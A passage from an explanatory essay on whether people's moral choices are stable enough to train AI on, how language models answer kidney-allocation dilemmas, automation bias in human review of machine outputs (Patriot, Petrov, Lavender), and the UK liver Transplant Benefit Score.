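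Whatever the courts decide, a refusal like Anthropic's has limited reach, because a company can withhold only its own product and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions.

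## Whether people's moral choices are steady enough to learn from

Treaties and military directives can call for human judgement without defining it, but computer scientists who want to learn it from people's choices have to make assumptions about those choices. They have to assume that a respondent who gives the kidney to Boris today would do the same next week, and that her choice reflects a preference she already had. The most direct tests of these assumptions use invented kidney patients much like Ana and Boris.

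### The same patients on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two patients 60 times a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be hard, appeared in every session, with the patients and their traits reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, all of whom had answered at least 300 questions.

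In one hard choice between two patients, the first would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, was underweight and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years of life, had waited 3 years, was obese and had no dependants. People chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

On the easy pairs, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the hard pairs in the second study, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies, a little wider than its tables support.) Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs, and a few split their answers to a hard pair evenly.

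If someone departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, two of her answers to the same question, picked at random, will conflict about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). This is a problem for surveys of this kind, because they almost always ask each question only once.

Carelessness does not explain the changes well. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they reversed fewer than 2% of their choices when asked to do so. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer. They changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

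This is a problem because close calls are the most informative questions. If one patient would gain 20 years and another 2, and both have waited equally long, the answer reveals nothing about *w*, the weight of a year's waiting. The choice between Ana and Boris reveals a good deal, since their order flips when *w* is 1. But respondents whose own *w* is near 1 are also the most likely to waver on that choice.

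Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Even models of a simulated respondent who always followed the same rules agreed on only 88.6%, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers.

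Both samples were small, and the respondents had no stake in the outcome. But similar changes occur in dilemmas closer to war. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgement on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

### When people may decline to choose

Most surveys also force people to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while the other group of 62 could choose to flip a coin instead. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

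People who wanted to flip a coin between two patients still leaned towards one of them, but did not want to decide on that basis. Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when the two patients seem equal to them. If that were true, people who wanted to flip a coin would split evenly when forced to choose, and the more popular patient in each pair would get 77% of the votes. In the group that had to choose, that patient got 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who would have preferred a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time.

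In one comparison, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. A model trained only on the forced choices would learn a strong preference from a difference that most people thought was too small to decide the matter.

In a second study, 132 people who had the coin option each answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations on the 106 who used the coin at least once. In the table, *u* is the score that a person's choices imply for a patient, and λ is a threshold the researchers estimated for each person.

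| Explanation | The person flips a coin when | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | the difference between *u*(A) and *u*(B) is below λ | 29 |
| Both are deserving | *u*(A) and *u*(B) are both above λ | 22 |
| The patients are too different | the difference is above λ | 11 |
| Neither is deserving enough | *u*(A) and *u*(B) are both below λ | 8 |
| Neither is better in every respect | no patient leads on every trait by at least λ | 0 |

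A neural network, whose predictions come with no explanation, best fitted another 30 people, and simpler baseline models best fitted the remaining six. These counts are rough because the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers, but they suggest people choose the coin for different reasons.

The reason someone flips a coin affects what a hospital should do. Suppose one person flips a coin when scores are less than 1 point apart, and another does so whenever both patients score above 12. If *w* is 1.1, Ana scores 13.1 and Boris 13.6, so both people would flip a coin. If Boris had waited eight years instead of six, he would score 15.8. The first person would then choose him, while the second would still flip a coin. To follow the second person's view, a hospital would have to hold a lottery among all patients with high enough scores, even when those scores are far apart.

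### What a simple formula leaves out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between patients. Many said their approach was best described as weighting the traits and adding them up, as the hospital's formula does. However, they could say only which traits mattered more, not their exact weights, and their explanations often didn't fit a simple sum.

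Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise treated a trait unevenly. Some counted waiting time only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One of them, comparing families with one child and families with two, said "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A formula that adds the same number of points for every child cannot represent her view.

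The importance of one trait also depended on others. Two interviewees gave weight to a patient's children only if the children or the patient were young. Others ignored a small difference in waiting time when the difference in expected years of life was large, but used it to choose between patients who were otherwise similar. A weighted sum gives each year of waiting the same value in every comparison.

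More flexible models can handle thresholds and interactions, but it is harder for them to learn why a trait matters. Some interviewees counted waiting time because it signalled urgency, others because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and others because they thought the person who had waited longest should go first. Their choices could all imply the same *w*. If a new treatment made waiting safe but no less unpleasant, those who cared about urgency would want a lower *w*, while the others might not. A model of their old choices could not tell the two groups apart.

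Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that more information might change their answer. The sample is too small to show how common each pattern is, but the interviews show that the survey methods can miss reasoning that people readily describe.

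### Nine language models and one kidney

Language models seem much steadier than people. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine of them 14 of the choices that McElfresh and colleagues had put to people. The patients were 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old, had up to two drinks a day before diagnosis and had up to two dependants. Nine of the choices varied one trait and five varied more than one. Each model made every choice 60 times.

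The table shows the share of answers that differed from the most common answer to each question. For the models, this is the model's own most common answer. The table leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ninth model, because the paper's comparison does not include it.

| Respondent | Answers against the majority |
|---|---|
| People | 17.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57% |
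| GPT-4o | 2.98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24% |

The figure for people measures how much individuals disagree with each other, while the figures for the models measure how much one model varies when it repeats the same series. To compare steadiness, researchers would have to ask the same person repeatedly, as Boerstler and colleagues did. Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that a hospital that used a single model for every case would lose the variety of views that many doctors bring. This is a good reason to worry about relying on one model, but it does not show that the model is steadier than a doctor.

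The models were also less steady than the table suggests. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 6 when the researchers shuffled the order of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change its choices under either test. Almost all the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependants.

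The number of dependants was also the factor on which the models differed most from people. All the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers, as the majority of people did. When only the number of dependants differed, people preferred the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer. It chose a patient with one dependant over an otherwise identical patient with two in 92% of runs. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants in such cases, but their choices differed from people's when the patients' age or drinking also varied.

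Dickerson and colleagues then tested the models on the pairs from Boerstler's study. The models made the same choices as people in the easy pairs, but in several hard ones most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to years gained and to hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. Boris, whose claim rests largely on his six years of waiting, would probably do worse with these models than with the public.

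Offering the models a coin flip changed little. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less often than people did. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely declined to choose.

Further training helped somewhat. The team trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when it had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also choose the coin. A decision tree, a far simpler kind of model, scored 78% and 64%. None of these figures could have reached 100%, because the models did not know whose decision they were predicting. If people split 70–30 on a pair, predicting the majority choice is right only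 70% of the time.

The trained models did start to choose the coin flip, which people used to decline to choose, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

These models are no longer current, so the results are better evidence of how much the priorities of such systems can vary than of what today's systems would decide.

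### Ratings of machine moral advice

Other studies appear to show that language models are good at moral reasoning. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

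The British Psychological Society describes a similar study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues. In it, 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations, one in each pair by a human and one by an AI. They tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so this comparison was easier for the AI to win than the one with Appiah. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni's study, attributes the higher ratings to style.

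These ratings measure how readers respond to moral writing. They are useful if the aim is to help someone think through a family quarrel, since advice that readers find thoughtless is unlikely to help. But chatbots' training rewards highly rated answers, so high ratings may show only that the training worked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, thinks such results should be treated with caution because the columnist's questions are so difficult.

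Good ratings are also weak evidence of consistency. A model could write a thoughtful defence of giving the kidney to Ana, and an equally thoughtful defence of giving it to Boris when someone describes him first. A reader who saw only one answer would have no reason to mark it down. People who write to an advice column can also ignore the reply, but Boris can't ignore the hospital's decision.

### Noise, or no single answer

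People's answers may change because moods and slips sometimes obscure their settled views. If so, a model that averages out these errors would represent a person better than any one of her answers. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time for this reason. If someone departs from her real view 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of five answers will be wrong about 2% of the time.

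The other explanation is that her values do not settle the case, just as they may not settle whether she should become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Averaging her answers would then give a precise *w* that she does not hold.

People's answers may also change because they are learning. A respondent who chooses Ana in the first five sessions and Boris in the last five gets the same stability score as one who switches back and forth at random. But the first respondent has probably changed her mind, so a hospital should use her later answers.

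The evidence so far supports a mix of explanations. The slower responses and the requests for a coin flip suggest that many changes of answer are more than slips. But people who wanted the coin flip seem to have leaned towards one patient, which suggests that many of them had a weak preference.

A better experiment could separate the explanations:

1. Researchers ask several hundred people, including kidney patients and donors, about the same hard pairs on ten different days. Respondents can choose either patient or say that either choice would be acceptable.
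2. The researchers show everyone who changed an answer both of their choices and ask which they now stand by.
3. A month later, half the respondents see the original pairs again. The other half see them with one extra year of life for one of the patients.

If the changes were noise, most people should reject one of their two answers and still stand by the other a month later. Where the patients had seemed nearly equal, the extra year should tip the choice. If the case has no single answer for them, people should stand by both choices, and the extra year should make little difference. If people were learning, they should mostly reject their earlier answer.

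Even this experiment would show only which answers follow from people's values, and those answers can be consistent but wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger.

The results would still help a hospital decide how to handle close calls. If the changes in people's answers are noise, the hospital can estimate *w* from repeated answers and apply it. If people accept either choice, a lottery would represent their views better than software that always picks the same patient. An insurer or an army has less need of a lottery when its doctors or officers waver, because the insurer can keep paying for the treatment and the army can hold its fire.

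## Whether a person who must approve the machine's output really judges

Even a hospital or an army that can defend the weights its system uses will usually want someone who can reject the result in a particular case. A doctor can stop the kidney ranking when it overlooks Ana's earlier donation, and an officer can call off a drone when a bus drives into the valley. Both safeguards assume that the person can disagree with the machine and sometimes will. Pilots and air defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades, and their record gives some idea of how well that assumption holds.

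### Automation bias

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

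Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can also lead people to do nothing, as when a pilot misses a slow drift in altitude because no alarm sounds. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and still defer to the machine. A doctor who doesn't open Ana's file shows the weak form, and more time might help. It would do little for a doctor who shows the strong form, reading that Ana once gave a kidney to her brother but assuming the software must have allowed for it.

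Experience offers only limited protection against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. In a later study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. A heavy workload does not fully explain the bias, because it also appears in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace.

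A biased person and a good machine can still do better together than the person alone. Suppose the automated checklist indicates the wrong engine in 10 of 1,000 fires, and pilots follow it in three-quarters of those cases. They would shut down the wrong engine seven or eight times, compared with 30 times if pilots using a traditional checklist choose the wrong engine in 3% of fires. Passengers are safer with the automated checklist, but the pilots catch only two or three of its ten errors. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't show that the person is judging.

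People can also trust machines too little. After seeing software make a mistake, some reject its advice even when it outperforms them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that background knowledge of AI helps explain which way people err. They tested this in a separate study from the military AI survey described earlier, giving identification tasks in a security setting to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had help from either a human or an AI, which the researchers described as highly competent or less competent.

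People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also made a difference. A short course might make a sceptical recruit overconfident, but the results cannot show this because the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge. Members of the public answering a survey are also in a very different position from officers under fire.

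### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot classifies objects from radar data. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the operators' screen indicated that such a missile was coming directly towards them. They sent the coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.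 They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew had little that might have made them doubt the symbol. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They did not have the codes for a second identification signal. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of being limited to the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But people who think a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

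Jovchevski and colleagues cite both shootings as cases of automation bias, and write that operators had noticed some displays were incorrect. That would justify general distrust of the system. But the ministry's summary mentions nothing on the screen to suggest that this object was an aircraft, so the crew that fired on the Tornado seem to have lacked contrary evidence more than they ignored it. The US investigation found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

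In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened when commanders added a human check after the Tornado incident. Units switched their launchers to standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a "second look". Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F-18.

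The procedure required human approval, and an officer gave it without realising that the order would launch an attack. Supporters of tracing would say that the officer did not understand what the system could do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

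The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. The board blamed the shooting down of friendly aircraft on poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic protocol better suited to heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

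That ratio makes even a very accurate system misleading. Suppose Patriot mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be for allied aircraft, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. An operator who knows only the 99.99% figure can't tell how often an alarm is likely to be false.

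### What let Petrov doubt

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds.

In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Still, he said he had put the chances that the alarm was real at about 50 percent.

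Petrov had information that did not come from the satellites, including his own understanding of how a nuclear war would probably begin. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable reason for doubt, since a single anti-radiation missile is a plausible attack. Petrov also had several minutes, and his task was to report what he thought was happening, whereas the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire before the supposed missile hit them.

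Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a machine under great pressure, and it suggests what helped him do so. People often cite it as proof that a human must stay in the loop, but one correct decision by one man does not show how often others would overrule a machine. If an officer had used the same reasoning to dismiss a small but real attack, his case would have become an argument for automation.

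### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, described how Israel used AI to select targets in Gaza. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said that software called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the software marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

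According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked about two weeks into the war and found that it was right in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

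If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those marked were not militants. The number could be higher, because the same officer said the army lowered the rating threshold on days it ran short of targets. Checking the target's sex could reveal that a woman had been marked by mistake, but not that a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, an error +972 Magazine's sources called common.

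Two sources also said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. These allowances resemble the table in Arkin's ethical governor, except that Arkin's entries were hypothetical. If the account is accurate, someone had decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable before the approving officer saw a target's name.

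The army denies much of this. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess expected civilian harm for each strike. It also rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

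+972 Magazine did not name its sources, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. Parts of the two accounts are compatible, since an army can require independent checks that its officers do not make. But the accounts conflict directly over whether software rated people. On that point, +972 Magazine has further evidence from a 2023 lecture, in which an Israeli intelligence commander described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. He also said people make the final decisions. The lecture is evidence that such a tool existed, but it does not support the claim about 20 seconds.

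An officer who had used Lavender defended it by saying he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is Arkin's argument about anger, and it has some force. But according to +972 Magazine, people set the threshold and the civilian allowances during the same weeks, so anger may have shaped those instead.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if officers had no time to verify targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the software, not automation bias. The distinction matters for the remedy, because teaching officers to be more sceptical achieves little if their commanders give them 20 seconds to verify a target.

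That shortage of time also differed from the Patriot crew's, because no incoming missile set the deadline. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took half an hour, 100 officers working eight-hour days would need about 23 days, though a proper investigation of each name might take much longer than half an hour. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that officers did not want to invest manpower in junior militants. An insurer makes the same kind of choice when it gives its doctors a few moments to sign each refusal.

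### The 2026 war with Iran

Less is publicly known about Iran, but US officials have said the Maven software helped with the strikes, so the use of AI-assisted targeting is not in serious doubt. Davidovic adds that the war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revealed how widely the US military uses language models.

It is less clear how far software determined which targets the military struck. Jungherr and colleagues say only that the strikes were "reportedly" based on AI-enabled target selection, and that reports of civilian casualties reinforced existing concerns. Civilian deaths can also result from old intelligence or from a commander's decision to accept them.

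An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve the daily average of about 340 in under two hours. If each target took an hour, 43 officers working eight-hour shifts could do it, and the US military could easily find that many. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need records of what the officers looked at and which proposals they rejected.

### When oversight protects the system

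Ben Green, an American researcher on government technology, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also concluded that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge instead of fixing the algorithm.

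A weak human check can do harm by making an automated system seem more trustworthy than it is. If an insurer's software refused rehabilitation with no doctor involved, patients and regulators might demand proof that the software worked. They may be less likely to do so if a doctor signs each refusal letter, even if the doctor never opens the patients' files. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the insurer can also blame the doctor.

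Green studied civilian government, but Hawley describes something similar in air defence. For about 20 years, US rules required "positive human control" over systems such as Patriot without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials were confident that they met the requirement even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

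Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve its use. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the person reviewing the algorithm's output. The objection is that imperfect oversight may still catch some errors while the agency gathers evidence. That is a good reason to keep a doctor in place, but it doesn't justify telling patients that she has judged their cases.

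### Which remedies have been tried

The Tornado inquiry makes a good case for delay, but its conclusion about what would have happened with more time is an estimate. The second look before the F-18 shooting was closer to a real test of delay, and it failed because the officer misunderstood what the order would do. Supporters of automation also hope it will free people for more important work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", handing technical details to software would leave more time for matters such as compliance with the law of war. According to +972 Magazine, the time saved in Gaza went into producing more targets.

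After 2003 the US Army added cases like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He thought that training remained too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. So the Army has made modest changes to training, with disappointing results, but has not tried the long practice on difficult cases that he recommends. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also recommends training, along with better design and procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and military air defence. Such case studies help to explain how accidents happen, but they are not a way to measure how many accidents a remedy would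 prevent.

Access to independent information does not ensure that a person judges independently. Most of Mosier's pilots followed the checklist even though their instruments contradicted it. A hospital could ask a doctor to write down her own view of Ana and Boris before she sees the ranking. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction through "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasoning, and "defeaters", which give them grounds to doubt a recommendation. They argue on philosophical grounds that both would make users' trust more critical, so researchers would still have to measure the effect.

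Newer software may remove contrary evidence before an officer sees it. Davidovic imagines a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour while a camera system measures 38. An AI agent could infer that both have detected the same vehicle and report a single track. This would usually help, but if there were two vehicles, one of them carrying a family, the officer would see only one track and have no reason to ask about the other vehicle. An officer can check such a system only if it lets her see the original readings and where they disagree.

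An organisation can review the whole system by testing a sample of cases and correcting the software, instead of examining every case. The reported check on Lavender was this kind of review. If the staff examined 300 people and found 90% accuracy, the true figure was probably between about 87% and 93%, which is a reasonable measurement. But the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time, so lowering the threshold called for a new check.

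Sampling suits insurers better. A second doctor could examine 300 refusals a month without knowing what the software had recommended, and the insurer could reopen every similar case if she found a pattern of mistakes. But a sample would probably miss a rare case like Ana's, so sampling cannot fully replace a doctor who reads the file.

### When approval is more than a formality

How often people overrule the software can be a misleading measure of whether they are judging, though organisations sometimes cite it as proof. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals of care, 100 of them wrong, and two doctors each review all 1,000.

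| | Wrong refusals overturned (of 100) | Correct refusals overturned (of 900) | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 5 | 45 | 95% |
| Doctor B | 45 | 5 | 95% |

Both doctors overturn 50 refusals. Doctor A overturns 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, which is no better than picking at random. Doctor B catches nearly half of the errors and seldom overturns a correct refusal. To tell them apart, the insurer has to know which refusals were wrong. It could plant cases with known errors among the real ones, as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that their staff check. An army could do the same in exercises, where a wrongly approved target would not be bombed.

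The cases suggest five conditions for approval that involves real judgement:

1. The person has enough time to examine the evidence, and can wait without disaster. The Tornado crew had a minute and thought they were under attack.
2. The person sees evidence that does not come through the machine's own conclusion, as Petrov did.
3. The person knows how often the machine is wrong in the present setting, and what their own action will trigger. The officer in the F-18 case did not know the second.
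4. The person can refuse without punishment, and the refusal has an effect. Officers who work under constant demands for more targets will find this hard.
5. Someone regularly measures whether the person rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

The fifth condition lets an auditor check whether the others are working, but only for errors that someone can identify. An auditor can find that Lavender marked the wrong man or that a model misread Boris's blood test. If the question is whether 15 deaths are excessive or how much Boris's waiting should count, the auditor can check only whether the person considered it and can give reasons.

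A transplant service can usually meet all five conditions, and an insurer could if it employed enough doctors. An army attacking fixed targets on its own schedule could meet most of them. A crew facing a mass missile attack cannot meet them all, and Hawley accepts that such attacks call for a high level of automation. In that case, the judgements that matter are the commander's decision to switch to automatic mode and the decision to switch it off once many friendly aircraft are in the air.

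## What happens to solidarity when it is written as a score

A doctor who reviews a kidney ranking can ask whether it treats particular patients correctly, but she usually can't change which factors the formula counts. Someone chose those factors earlier for everyone who depends on the same supply of organs, and that choice can strengthen or weaken solidarity among them. Formulas now help decide who receives a donated liver in Britain and how long some older Americans stay in rehabilitation. A recent proposal would use one to decide which families get humanitarian aid first.

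### The Transplant Benefit Score

Until 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre estimated which of its own patients needed one most, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A very ill patient in one region could therefore miss out on a liver that went to a less ill patient in another.

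In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national list for livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria. Each time such a liver becomes available, a computer ranks most of the compatible adults by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score in this way:

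score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without a transplant

Statisticians estimate both terms from the records of earlier patients. The subtraction gives a high score only to patients who would soon die without a transplant and would live much longer with one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains that a working group chose this approach after looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients join it. The surgeon can still decline a liver for the patient at the top of the ranking.

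Two invented patients show what the five-year limit does. Carla is 32 and David is 64, and the same liver would suit both.

| | Carla, 32 | David, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with the transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Years of life without it | 3 | 1 |
| Full gain | 27 | 11 |
| Years with the transplant, counting at most five | 5 | 5 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

David gets the liver, although Carla would gain 16 more years from it than he would. The real score also allows for the chance that a patient dies early, but the limit works in the same way. Raising the limit to ten years would still leave Carla behind, with a score of 7 to David's 9. She comes first only if the limit is longer than 14 years. David leads partly because of the limit and partly because he has less time left without a transplant.

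A good argument for putting David first is that Carla can wait and he can't. If she receives another liver in two years, both of them get a transplant, whereas David would be dead by then if she had gone first. But this works only if Carla's turn comes. If patients like David keep joining the list, they may overtake her every time until she is as ill as they are.

### What critics found by testing the score

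In a 2024 modelling study, Attia and others found the same pattern in more realistic data. They combined representative synthetic data with the records of patients assessed by the Edinburgh transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe by a standard measure.

The model predicted almost the same survival after a transplant for both groups, 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones, out of a maximum of 1,826. This limit removed nearly all of the advantage that young patients might have had. The difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

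That last figure is uncertain because few patients are still waiting after two years. NHS Blood and Transplant had so little data on longer waits that it used other registries to estimate how survival would continue. A young patient's place on the list can therefore depend on a survival forecast for a wait longer than almost any in the records.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes the 2024 study and says the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. The groups ask the service to emphasise later years more, now that more data exist. This would probably narrow the gap without putting the young far ahead. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which follows patients for longer, estimates an average gain of 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50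 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70. Its method also has a cut-off, so it may still understate what the youngest gain.

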